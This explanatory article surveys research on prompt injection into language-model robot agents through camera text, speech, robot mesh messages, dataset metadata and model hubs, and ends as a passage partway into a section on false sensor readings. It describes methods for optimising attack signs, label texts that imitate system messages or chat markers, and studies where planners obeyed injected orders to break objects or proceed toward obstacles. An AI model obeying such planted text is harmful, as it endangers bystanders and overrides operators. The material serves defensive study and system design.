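# Prompt injection into robot agents through sensors, robot messages, dataset metadata and model hubs

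## How a robot agent builds its prompt and where outside text enters

A robot agent is a robot, or a group of robots, whose actions come from a language model that can call tools. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, the model picks the next step, and software carries out that step with wheels, arms or grippers. To pick sensibly, the model needs information about the robot's surroundings. Much of that information is text that nobody on the operator's side wrote, such as a label in front of the camera, a message from another robot, or the description of a downloaded file.

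Prompt injection means placing content in a model's context so that the model acts on it against the operator's wishes. The context is all the text and images the model receives for one decision. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in software agents that read web pages and email. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) points out that an injection that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can contribute to a collision or send the machine into a restricted zone when the model steers a robot.

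### One decision cycle

Strands Robots, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, has a fairly typical design. It presents a robot to a language model as one more tool, next to file readers and search functions. A cycle runs like this:

1. The operator states a task, such as picking up a red cube.
2. Software assembles the context. It joins the task to the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, recent observations, stored notes and any messages that have come in. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, a component called the Prompt Builder does this job.
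3. The planner answers. The planner is the language or vision-language model that turns a task and observations into actions or tool calls. Its answer is either a final reply or a request to run a tool with certain values.
4. Software checks the request against the tool's declared format and runs the tool. With a robot, this usually brings in a second model, the policy, which turns observations and a short instruction into motor commands. NVIDIA's GR00T, for example, takes camera images, joint positions and an instruction in words, and returns new target positions for the joints, as Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Labs* explains.
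5. The result goes back into the context, and the planner runs again.

The planner and the policy work at different speeds. In Strands Agents' *Robots Sim*, the sample code for one simulation tool has the policy execute ten steps and then return camera images and state to the planner, which may change the instruction for the next ten. An outsider who influences the planner therefore doesn't need to understand motors, because the policy carries out a changed instruction as it would any other.

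The loop that Strands Agents describes adds every tool call and result to the conversation history, so text that enters in the second cycle is normally still there in the ninth. The history has only two kinds of message, "user" and "assistant". The operator's request, tool results and images are all user messages. Their content types differ, but a photograph of a bin label has the same role as an order from the operator.

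Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, built a smaller pipeline that makes the path of the text easier to follow. A simulated wheeled robot ran on ROS 2, open-source software that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages. Text-recognition software read the words on an object and put them in the user message. The model answered with a label for one of two zones, and fixed code turned the label into wheel speeds. Another program sorted 360 distance readings from the laser scanner into eight directions, kept the shortest distance in each, and turned the results into a written description of the surroundings. That description went into the system prompt, the most trusted part of the context, where developers normally keep their own rules. So even a sensor that produces only numbers can add text to the prompt.

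### Instructions and data in one stream

Mixing commands with data is an old engineering problem, and engineers have usually fixed it by separating the two physically or logically. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the telephone network, where control signals once shared a line with voices. In the 1980s, the Signaling System 7 standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so a caller could no longer control the network by whistling into the handset. Similarly, a program can send a database the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database engine never runs the text as a command.

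A language model receives instructions and other text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one databases have for injection attacks. Developers tag text by its source, such as the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give some of these roles more weight than others. Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes these roles internally.

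Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that only the tags differed, and then ran them on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The scores depended on the wording and hardly at all on the tags. In the result most relevant to robots, text written in the style of a user but placed inside a tool tag scored 88% as user text and 9% as tool output in one model. An order on a web page or a label would reach a robot's model in this form.

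Ye and colleagues also checked whether the classifier scores predicted successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make a software agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most. In another test, they reworded injected passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is decent evidence that style causes part of the effect. None of these tests involved a robot, and the detailed case comes from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025.

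Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can close the gap completely. They ask only that decisions such as whether to run a tool depend on the meaning of outside text, not on its encoding.

- Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representation. If someone tries to tell from a representation which kind it was, and both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even a perfect judge gets 5% of cases wrong.
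- The attention mechanism, through which a model combines information from different positions in the text, mixes untrusted positions into the states that produce tool calls and refusals.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways to rephrase or encode a sentence have no limit, so training can't certify that all of them lead to the same decision.

The first step is easy to accept for single tokens, because the word "move" has the same starting vector in the operator's order and on a bin label. Deeper in the network, where surrounding words have altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues make it plausible. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that a model will resist every attack, so a model could still resist nearly every attack that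 anyone tries.

The practical conclusion is still fairly settled. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. Pant and colleagues list designs that their theorem doesn't cover, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text and a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls may run. A robot builder who buys access to a finished model can't redesign its encoders, but can put a policy engine between the model and the motors.

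### Direct, indirect, and what falls outside

In direct prompt injection, an attacker types or speaks hostile instructions into the channel where the robot expects the operator's request. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material that the model reads while working. David C gives the example of a job applicant with no access to the screening system who hides a sentence in a CV, which the screening model then follows as an order to approve the candidate.

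Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* explains that jailbreaking is an attacker's goal, getting a model past its built-in safety rules, while prompt injection is a method that can serve this goal or others. For example, an injected order to put a box on the wrong pallet does what the attacker wants without breaking a safety rule. Injected scene text works because the vision system reads it correctly, unlike a wordless image perturbation, which works by making the system see something that isn't there.

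Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this last distinction in their survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, because the remedies differ. Altered pixels call for more robust perception. With a printed sign, the camera works correctly, but the planner treats a description of the scene as a command. Some cases, such as false laser readings, fall between the two. Dorzhiev counts these as prompt injection in a broad sense because software turns them into prompt text, even though the attacker writes no words.

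### Four routes into the context

Strands Labs' *Security considerations*, the security page for Strands Robots, names four routes besides the operator's prompt by which untrusted content can reach the agent:

- task instructions that arrive over the mesh, the network on which robots find each other and exchange status, sensor data and commands;
- text in camera images and other observations, once software returns it to the context;
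- dataset metadata, the descriptive files stored with a dataset, such as task sentences and the layout of the recordings;
- descriptions of models and checkpoints from a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish. A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that a robot can load.

The advice to treat all four as untrusted comes from developers who know where their own code puts text, but no experiments accompany it. It also needs qualifying, because a route is open only if some tool passes the text to the planner. For example, metadata reaches the context if the planner opens it to find out what a dataset contains, but not if a training script parses and discards it.

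Only part of the traffic on the mesh, too, is natural language. Strands Labs' *Multi-robot mesh* lists a heartbeat sent twice a second, and joint positions and task status sent ten times a second, all of which leave little room for free text. But robots can also send each other commands in plain language, such as an instruction to pick up a cube. The same page says every robot joins the mesh automatically, while Strands Agents' *Robots working together* says the mesh is off by default, so it is worth checking which is true of the installed version.

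Published threat models draw the lines in much the same places. Nagaraja and colleagues model a ground robot, a nearby server that prepares its prompts, and a planner in the cloud. One trust boundary encloses the server and another encloses the robot. Information crosses these boundaries, or reaches the plan from outside them, at six points:

- the operator's interface;
- the link to the cloud model;
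- an external camera;
- outside services that supply data;
- the wireless link to the robot;
- the robot's contact with its surroundings.

They then trace three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's movement. The first starts with a crafted request from the operator's side, the second with text in view of a camera, and the third with a poisoned answer from an outside service. The cloud model consults that service on its own, so the server near the robot has no record of the exchange. In the first attack, they found that no component between the interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The analysis is conceptual, and they leave tests on a physical robot for later. It covers a single robot and excludes attacks on the model supply chain, so camera text is the only one of the four Strands routes clearly within its scope.

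Liu and colleagues use a broader scheme of twelve attack surfaces and classify each attack by the first boundary that the attacker directly compromises, wherever the damage appears. A misleading sign therefore belongs to the physical surroundings even if it leads to a bad motor command, and a false message from a peer belongs to communication between robots. Dataset metadata could belong to context if the planner reads it while the robot is working, or to the supply chain if it is used in training.

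Research on these surfaces is uneven. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, ten involve text and signs in the surroundings, four involve messages between robots, and two involve memory, retrieved documents and similar context. Sixteen involve the supply chain, but the ones they discuss are mostly backdoors in trained weights rather than text planted in description files. They warn that such counts measure academic attention and are a poor guide to risk.

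*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, adds web pages, documents, QR codes and voice to the list of carriers, and recommends against letting the language model control actuators directly.

### A packing cell

In this example, a cart and a robot arm share a packing cell in a parts warehouse, and each has its own planner. Strands Agents presents its toolkit with a similar setting, in which an agent requests the next bin of parts from a mobile robot and then has an arm load them into a fixture.

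The operator types one sentence, asking the cart and the arm to pack an order of brass fittings. The cart drives along the shelves and photographs bin labels until it finds the right one. Back at the cell, it sends the arm a message that the bin is in place, with a request to hold the tray steady. The arm records its movements as it packs and adds them to a dataset that the team downloaded from a hub. Its planner first reads the task sentences in the dataset's metadata so that the new recordings will match the existing ones. In the afternoon, fittings of a new shape arrive and the arm keeps dropping them, so its planner searches the hub for a better checkpoint, compares the descriptions, and downloads one.

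Apart from that one typed sentence and the developers' own instructions, nearly everything in the two contexts came from somewhere else.

| Where text enters | What the planner receives | Who outside the team could shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Bin label | Words in the camera image, or a transcript of them | The supplier, a visitor, anyone who can put a sticker on a bin |
| Speech, if the cart has a microphone | A transcript | Anyone within earshot, or a loudspeaker |
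| Sensor summary | A sentence about obstacles that software wrote from distance readings | Someone who can feed in false readings, and so choose what the sentence reports |
| Mesh message | A report or request in plain language | Someone who can join the mesh, who controls the other robot, or whose text the other robot passes on |
| Dataset metadata | Task sentences, field names, notes | The publisher, and anyone with write access to the files |
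| Checkpoint description | The model's page on the hub | Any account holder |
| Saved notes | Text that the planner stored in earlier cycles | Anyone who got text in by another route on an earlier day |

Saved notes are easy to overlook as a source of outside text because the robot wrote them itself. Nagaraja and colleagues observe that once injected content reaches the session memory, it can return every time the Prompt Builder retrieves it, without further action by the attacker. Injected text can also move from one route to another. For example, words on a bin label enter the cart's context, and the cart's planner may repeat them in a message to the arm, which works with the cart every day.

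### Source, authority and truth

Each of these inputs needs three separate checks: who sent it, whether that sender may give orders, and whether its content is true. An input can pass one check and fail another.

Suppose the arm receives a message that bin 14 is in place and holds the small fittings. A certificate shows that the cart sent it, and the cart is authorized to report on bins. But somebody swapped two labels on the shelf, and bin 14 holds the large fittings. The message is false even though its source and authority are valid, and it contains no hostile phrase for a filter to catch. Liu and colleagues make the same point about forged facts in general, noting that a planner can follow the operator's instruction and still produce the wrong plan because someone has tampered with its information about the state of the world.

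Suppose a genuine supplier label reads "return empty bins to dock 3". The supplier does collect its bins at dock 3, but that doesn't give it the authority to send the cart there in the middle of an order. Or suppose an unknown device on the mesh sends a message that the order has grown to forty fittings, and the operator has in fact raised it to forty. The arm should still ignore the message and get the figure from the operator's system, because nothing ties the device to anyone entitled to change an order, and its next message may be false.

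A checkpoint description is a milder case. It may come from a well-known laboratory's own account, and a publisher is entitled to describe its own model. A trial will show whether the model works with this particular gripper, and nothing on the page can authorise the arm to skip that trial.

Each count needs its own kind of check. Strands Labs separate the first two in a line about their mesh: "mTLS gives you identity; the ACL gives you least privilege." mTLS is mutual TLS, in which machines prove who they are with certificates, and an ACL is an access-control list, which sets out what each machine may send and receive. Neither shows whether bin 14 holds small fittings. To check that, the arm needs evidence that doesn't come from the cart, such as an image of the bin from its own camera. When one robot makes a claim to another, Liu and colleagues call for checking who issued it, whether that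 robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it.

Leaving these judgements to the planner would be unwise, because models readily mistake text that sounds like a user for text from a user. David C reports a simple rule from a discussion between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This works well for an assistant that sorts mail from strangers. Applied literally, it would stop the cart from doing its job, because the cart has to read a supplier's label to know where to drive, and the supplier has no right to drive it. The cart needs a more specific rule, under which the label may determine which of the bins on the operator's list the cart picks up, but may not add a destination, change the order or call another tool. Liu and colleagues propose something similar for robots generally, in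 which each piece of information would carry its source, its level of authorisation, a timestamp, evidence of its integrity, and the scope of what it may influence.

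## Written and spoken words in the robot's surroundings

The words on a bin label can reach the cart's planner in two ways. In the older design, which Dorzhiev's robot uses, text-recognition software adds the words to the prompt as plain text, without any information about the sticker or the shelf around them. In the newer design, a vision-language model receives the image itself. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a tokenizer turns the written prompt into vectors in the same space, and a language model processes both together. This process never transcribes the label, so a filter that checks strings cannot check the label's words unless the builder also runs text recognition.

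Speech-recognition software turns sound into text that normally doesn't identify the speaker. Many robots also take their legitimate orders by voice, so a passer-by's words reach the robot the same way as the operator's. The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, passes voice commands to a ChatGPT model that translates them into actions. heise's *39C3*, a December 2025 news report on a hacker congress, describes how researchers used carefully chosen sentences to make that model run commands on the robot's system.

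### Finding a sign that works

A sign with a plain order on it often fails to make a robot agent obey. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, a driving agent correctly stopped for pedestrians even though somebody was holding up a sign ordering it to go on. The agent drove when the sign showed the same word in different colours.

CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, searches for such combinations automatically. The attacker picks a wrong answer, such as landing on a crowded roof, and collects images of the scene. The search looks for one sign that produces this answer on as many of the images as possible, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. It has two stages:

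1. A language model proposes short phrases. Software pastes each phrase into the images, asks the target model for its decision, and reports the result back to the language model, which tries again. This produces a list of about ten candidates.
2. An optimiser varies the phrase and the colours together. It tries a batch of combinations, keeps those that misled the target most often, and draws the next batch from similar ones.

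The search needs only the target's answers. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) stresses that the attacker never has to break into the robot's software. But Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt and can query the same model beforehand. That is plausible for a mass-produced drone with public documentation, but less so for a private packing cell.

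Wording matters more than appearance. On the landing task, optimised colours with a poor phrase misled GPT-4o in 6% of cases. Phrases from the list in plain colours reached 26%, and the full combination reached 73%. On the police car identification task, phrases in plain colours were enough to reach 87%.

The main tests used three agents. A drone chose a roof for an emergency landing, a driving agent called DriveLM chose the next manoeuvre, and a tracking drone running CloudTrack looked for a police car. The landing and tracking images came from a simulator and the driving images from a public collection of street photographs, with the signs added digitally. Success means that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. These are the rates on images that the search had not used:

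| Task | Attacker's chosen answer | GPT-4o: without sign, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B: without sign, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | The crowded roof is the safe one | 0%, 71% | 22%, 52% |
| Driving | An unsafe manoeuvre | 2%, 82% | 33%, 51% |
| Tracking | A civilian car is the police car | 0%, 91% | 15%, 67% |

InternVL, a small open-weight model, chose the unsafe manoeuvre on a third of the driving images without an attack sign, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% as the best tracking result, but the highest figure in its result tables is 92.5%.

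Signs optimized for a single view did better on that view, with an 84% success rate for landing, but fell to 48% on new images. Patches that relied on disturbed pixels instead of readable words did much worse. On another open model, a patch covering 5.5% of the landing image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time.

Burbano and colleagues then had a drone fly through a simulated city and choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed among the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign falsely marking it as safe.

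In the physical test, a second vehicle blocked the path of a small robotic car, and the signs were printed on paper. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4% of cases. That rate rose to 88% with the sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with the sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. The results are based on photographs from the car's camera in different positions and lighting, so they appear to count wrong commands rather than collisions.

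GPT-4o's explanations in this test described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a crash, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

### Distance, angle, blur and light

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited attacker, who never queries the target system and doesn't know what its user has asked. The method ranks candidate texts by how accurately a separate, openly available model can read them in a scene, and uses a second open model to estimate which parts of the scene draw the most attention. The attacker puts the texts on ordinary objects such as paper bags, books and posters.

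The texts also address the robot by name, because this made commercial assistants more likely to obey in a small preliminary experiment. Ling and colleagues gave four assistants a name and showed them a picture that contained an order. All four obeyed when the order used their own name and ignored it when it used a different one. When the order used no name, two obeyed. The models seem to treat a name as a mark of authority, but anybody who has heard the robot's name can print it on a bag.

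In two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor spaces, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for most of the ten models and three kinds of task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16–35%. In navigation tasks on a real vehicle with a camera, the attack's success rates against six models ranged from 80% to 98%. However, a trial counts as a success if the attacker's intended word appears anywhere in the model's output, so a reply that mentions the word only to reject it would also count.

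The vehicle tests give the clearest picture of what injected text survives. Each cell shows the range across the six models.

| Condition | Easy | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 m: 81–99% | 3 m: 50–89% | 5 m: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | 0°: 67–99% | 45°: 53–82% | 60°: 3–31% |
| Blur from rough ground | None: 67–99% | Moderate: 64–82% | Strong: 25–55% |
| Light | Day: 61–100% | Dusk: 62–98% | Night: 55–97% |

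Distance and steep viewing angles greatly reduced the attack's success, but darkness had little effect. Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint holds up to about 45° but not at 60°. In simulation, success rates at 60° were higher but ranged from 5% to 76%. Distance probably reduced success mostly by making the object with the text smaller in the image. When the object filled 13% of the simulated image, success was 72–98%, and when it filled 3%, no model exceeded 38%.

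These percentages can understate the risk for a robot that moves, because a cart that can't read a label from five metres may drive up and read it from one, and the planner gets a new image in every cycle. People also can't reliably judge what the model can read. Ten volunteers gave text tilted by 45° the top mark for legibility, but at that tilt the attack's success rate in simulation fell to 34–65%.

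Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to their images, including the signs. Against GPT-4o, the landing attack's success rate stayed at about 72% and the tracking attack's fell from 91% to 80%. Both attacks on InternVL succeeded slightly more often with rain, so the words evidently remained readable. The language of the text mattered more. In Ling and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed Chinese, French and Spanish texts at rates of 87–88%, compared with 95% for English, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate dropped from 98% for English to about 20% for the other languages. A check that covers only English would therefore miss texts that some planners follow readily.

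### Text recognition and speech recognition

The best comparison between models in the older arrangement comes from Dorzhiev's simulated wheeled robot, which reads a label and drives to one of two zones. Dorzhiev wrote three versions of a label meant to redirect the robot to the wrong zone. One openly cancels the earlier instruction, another adds a line that imitates a system message, and the third imitates the markers that some chat models use to separate instructions from other text. Dorzhiev tested each version 100 times on each of five models and counted an attack as successful if the robot drove towards the wrong zone.

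| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Open cancellation | Imitated system message | Imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, about 13 billion active at a time | 99% | 93% | 61% |

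Size evidently doesn't predict resistance, since the smallest model and the 70-billion one have identical results. Dorzhiev suspects that training has taught the Qwen model and the smaller Llama to recognise the usual vocabulary of an override but not its structure, though he says the experiment doesn't test this. The results show little about size in general, because there is only one model of each size and the models come from different makers.

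The hundred runs are also less informative than they look, because each cell repeats the same text with the model's randomness set to zero. A score of 100% mostly shows that the model gives the same answer every time, and is little evidence of how it would respond to a hundred different labels. The repetition did help in one case. DeepSeek seemed to follow the imitated markers every time after five runs, but the figure was 61% after a hundred. Dorzhiev counts timeouts as failures for the attacker, and 15 of the 100 runs timed out. Among the runs that produced an answer, the rate was about 72%.

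A deeper limitation of the experiment is that its robot has no separate order from an operator. It takes its destination from the label even when nobody is attacking it, so the experiment measures which of two instructions on the same label the robot follows. The cart in the packing cell has an order from its operator and reads labels only to carry out that order, so its planner should have more grounds to reject a malicious instruction on a label.

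In the limited camera part of the study, Dorzhiev generated five small images of printed text, one of them blurred, and ran text recognition on them. It read the words in all five, and its only error was reading a capital letter in the blurred image as lowercase. This shows that text recognition can read clean print, but Dorzhiev did not capture any of the images with a camera.

For speech, a text-to-speech program read the three versions aloud, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed each recording once. DeepSeek then received each transcript 30 times. The robot went the wrong way in all 30 runs for two versions and in 29 for the version with imitated markers, where the remaining run timed out. Whisper transcribed that version with a word error rate of 92% and turned its markers into stray words, but the sentence kept enough of its meaning for the attack to work. The spoken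 version worked more often than the intact written one, which suggests that the markers weren't helping the attacker with this model. One recording and one transcript per version are too few to be sure.

The recordings were clean synthetic speech, with no background machinery and no distance from the microphone, and the experiment didn't measure how much noise would stop an attack. Transcription errors don't protect a robot when its planner can guess what a garbled sentence meant, and planners need that ability to understand their own operators.

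### Harmful orders

The texts described so far mostly call for ordinary actions, such as driving on or going to another zone. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, asked whether a planner would follow harmful instructions written in its surroundings. Their benchmark contains 3,957 such instructions for 544 views of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms in the household simulator AI2-THOR. About three quarters of the instructions involve damage to living things or objects, and the rest involve waste, self-destruction of the robot, or invasion of privacy.

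One language model drafts a text, a vision-language model predicts how a planner would respond to it, and an evaluator scores the result and suggests changes. This cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. Software then pastes the text onto the simulated camera image. GPT-4o judged whether the planner's answer amounted to harmful behaviour. By this measure, the success rate ranged from 0.21 for Claude 3.5 to 0.75 for Qwen3-VL, with GPT-4o at 0.59.

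Several features of the test raise the numbers. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the robot has no task from its user, so the text on the wall doesn't compete with another instruction. Qwen models drafted and tested the texts, which may explain part of Qwen3-VL's bad result. GPT-4o wrote the harmful instructions, served as the judge and was also one of the models tested.

One comparison within the study avoids most of these problems. The same unrefined harmful instructions succeeded at a rate of 0.29 when Li and colleagues typed them directly to the planner as requests, and at 0.57 when they pasted them into the scene. If this holds for other models, safety training to refuse harmful requests works less well when the request arrives as a picture of a notice.

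The position of the text made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' tests, with rates between 74% and 75% on the wall, the floor, a table and the camera lens. Ling and colleagues found rates of 70%, 82% and 87% at three spots in a real scene. Position probably mattered less in Li and colleagues' tests because text recognition could read about nine in ten of their texts wherever they put them, whereas a bag in a real corridor may be small or half turned away.

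Li and colleagues also tested texts meant to stop the robot from doing its task. Qwen3-VL successfully planned 60% of ordinary household tasks without an attack and 14% with one. GPT-4o fell from 53% to 13%, a relative drop of about 75%, although the paper reports 56.6%. DeepSeek-VL2 fell only two points, but it started at just 12%.

Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate for harmful instructions, but a Claude 3.5 model gave the attacker's chosen word in 98% of Ling and colleagues' basic vehicle tests. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but training against harm can lead a model to refuse an order to break a window without making it any more likely to refuse an order to stop or turn left. Orders like stopping or turning are the more likely problem for a packing cell.

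### Longer goals in a simulated kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a separate study from the threat model described earlier, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured how far injected text could direct a robot through a sequence of actions. They used LLaMAR, a planning framework with three language-model modules that break the task into subtasks, pick each action, and check which subtasks are finished. All three modules ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the robot worked in a single AI2-THOR kitchen with a limit of 30 steps.

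The robot's main task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and without interference it finished in seven of ten runs. Nagaraja and colleagues added text either to the task itself, which is direct injection, or to the list of things the robot had observed, which stands in for a notice in the kitchen. They tried five framings:

- a bare order;
- an order with a false claim of system authority;
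- a false notice that some of the food and crockery was contaminated;
- a false report that the fridge was out of use, with a new destination;
- an order in the format of the robot's own action commands.

Each combination of framing and route had five runs. Success is the share of the injected goal's steps that the simulator confirmed. For example, if the goal is to break two objects and every run breaks only one, the score is 0.5 even though no run reaches the full goal.

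The short goal was to break a mug and an egg. When placed among the observations, it scored an average of 0.63 across three framings (the claim of authority, the contamination notice and the command format). The longer goal was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. It scored 0.15 across the same three framings, with nine of 60 steps completed.

Part of the drop comes from the sequence, because the robot can't put the knife in a microwave it hasn't opened. But that applies equally to text in the task field, where the average fell only from 0.57 to 0.45, so something about the observation route must account for most of the difference.

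Nagaraja and colleagues argue that observed text reaches only the module that picks actions, while the module that makes subtasks keeps producing legitimate ones, which return the robot to its task. However, their diagram shows all three modules reading the observations, and in their later experiments the subtask module does pick up injected goals from them. The results better fit a weaker explanation, that text in the task field is treated as the task and shapes every later decision, while a notice among the observations competes with the original task about bread and lettuce. The scores for the bare order support this explanation, at 0.50 in the task field and only 0.20 among the observations.

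The paper reports that the two routes differ by at most 0.10 for the four other framings. Its table shows one exception, the false report about the fridge, which scored 0.20 among the observations and zero in the task field. With five runs of two steps each, 0.20 is two steps out of ten, so there is little data to support either the claim or the exception. The paper's summary of outcomes lists 19 of the 30 runs with the longer goal as having achieved it, but this category evidently includes partial success, because all 30 runs together completed only 36 steps, enough for at most nine full sequences.

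The effect on the robot's real work was often worse than these scores suggest. In all ten runs with the false fridge report, no food reached the fridge. The robot hardly ever carried out the alternative either, and instead got stuck. The claim of system authority also stopped all food deliveries.

Some damage was permanent. In another task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the injected text told it to break the mug. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to put it away, so it could not finish the task even if it later returned to its original instructions.

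### Missing cameras and old models

LLaMAR has no text recognition, so Nagaraja and colleagues wrote the injected text into the list of observations. They describe their success rates as an upper bound, since a robot using a real camera would sometimes misread the notice. Li and colleagues' pasted images are more realistic, but the text in them is always flat and usually sharp. Only the vehicle tests by Burbano and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues include a lens, printed paper and changing light. Both teams used small vehicles, and Ling and colleagues call their settings relatively controlled.

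Most of these planners are also old. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the first Gemini models are several generations behind those on sale in late 2026, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n were small even when they were new. This could bias the results in either direction. A newer model may be better at recognising an order it shouldn't follow, but it will probably also be better at reading small or slanted text. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o reads better, and Ling and colleagues suggest weak reading as a reason for Claude 3.5 Haiku's low rate. If they are right, some of the resistance in these tables comes from models failing to read the text, and it will disappear as vision improves.

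Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian news report, describes a demonstration that a team called BT6 presented at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. It used newer models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The team got the robot to behave aggressively towards a person using only input to its standard camera and microphone, without a stolen password or any change to the firmware. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a current commercial robot but not how often it works.

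### Information, but never orders

The simplest defence would be to hide all text from the planner. Ling and colleagues tried covering every piece of text in the image before the model saw it, and this reduced the attack more than anything else they tested. But it also removed the signs that a robot needs to find a room or a shop. Without text, the cart in the packing cell couldn't tell one bin from another. Burbano and colleagues mention self-driving cars that struggle when road workers direct traffic with signs. Those cars need to understand more text from strangers.

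Another option is for the robot to obey only people it can identify. This suits a closed group, such as a household or the staff of a packing cell, who can give orders through a logged-in tablet or headset. It fails on a public street or in a disaster zone, where the robot may have to respond to strangers. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission, its own physical state and its surroundings. This goal is sensible, but leaving the judgement to the planner alone is risky, because the same planner identified a possible crash and drove on.

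A firmer approach is to extend the rule for the cart's bin labels to every other kind of text and speech. For the packing cell, the division could look like this:

| Text or speech | What the robot may use it for | What it may never do because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bin or parcel label | Matching the object to an item in the operator's order | Add an item or a destination |
| Hazard notice | Slowing down, keeping away, asking the operator | Destroy, move or discard anything |
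| Assurance that something is safe or clear | Choosing where to look more closely | Skip a check of its own |
| Notice that a machine or dock is out of use | Checking the machine, reporting to the operator | Pick a substitute destination |
| Request from a bystander | Passing on a message | Start a new task |
| Shout to stop | Stopping, where stopping is safe | Follow whatever the same voice says next |

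The rows share the principle that outside text may make the robot more careful or help it carry out an existing order, but may not give it a new order or remove a precaution. Under this principle, the drone would still have had to confirm with its own sensors that the roof was clear, despite the false assurance on the rooftop. The contamination notice in the kitchen could have made the robot set the egg aside and ask, but not break it.

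Under this rule, anyone with a marker pen can still make the robot slow down, wait or call for help, and somebody who does so all day can bring the packing cell to a halt. Stopping is usually acceptable for a cart. It isn't a safe default for a drone in the air or a car on a railway crossing, so the builder has to define a different fallback for each situation. The rule also needs an exception on public roads, where vehicles must obey stop signs and road workers' signs. Even there, a vehicle can accept only the instructions that such signs normally give, and keep braking for pedestrians regardless of any sign beside them.

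## False sensor readings and false warnings

Some attacks give a robot false information without adding an instruction. For example, a forged sensor reading can show a wall in front of a cart, causing its planner to steer away. A filter for hidden instructions finds nothing, because a working sensor would send the same reading in front of a real wall. Liu and colleagues distinguish instruction integrity, which fails when someone adds an instruction, from fact integrity, which fails when the robot's description of the world is false.

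Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, compared false facts with injected commands in three simulated environments. The attacker had a fixed goal, such as making the robot pick up a tomato when the operator had asked for bread. In one version, the attacker put a command to do this in the scene description. In the other, the attacker changed existing entries so that this goal looked like the right way to do what the operator wanted. The changed entries could be an object's properties or location, the stage of the task, or the result of the last action.

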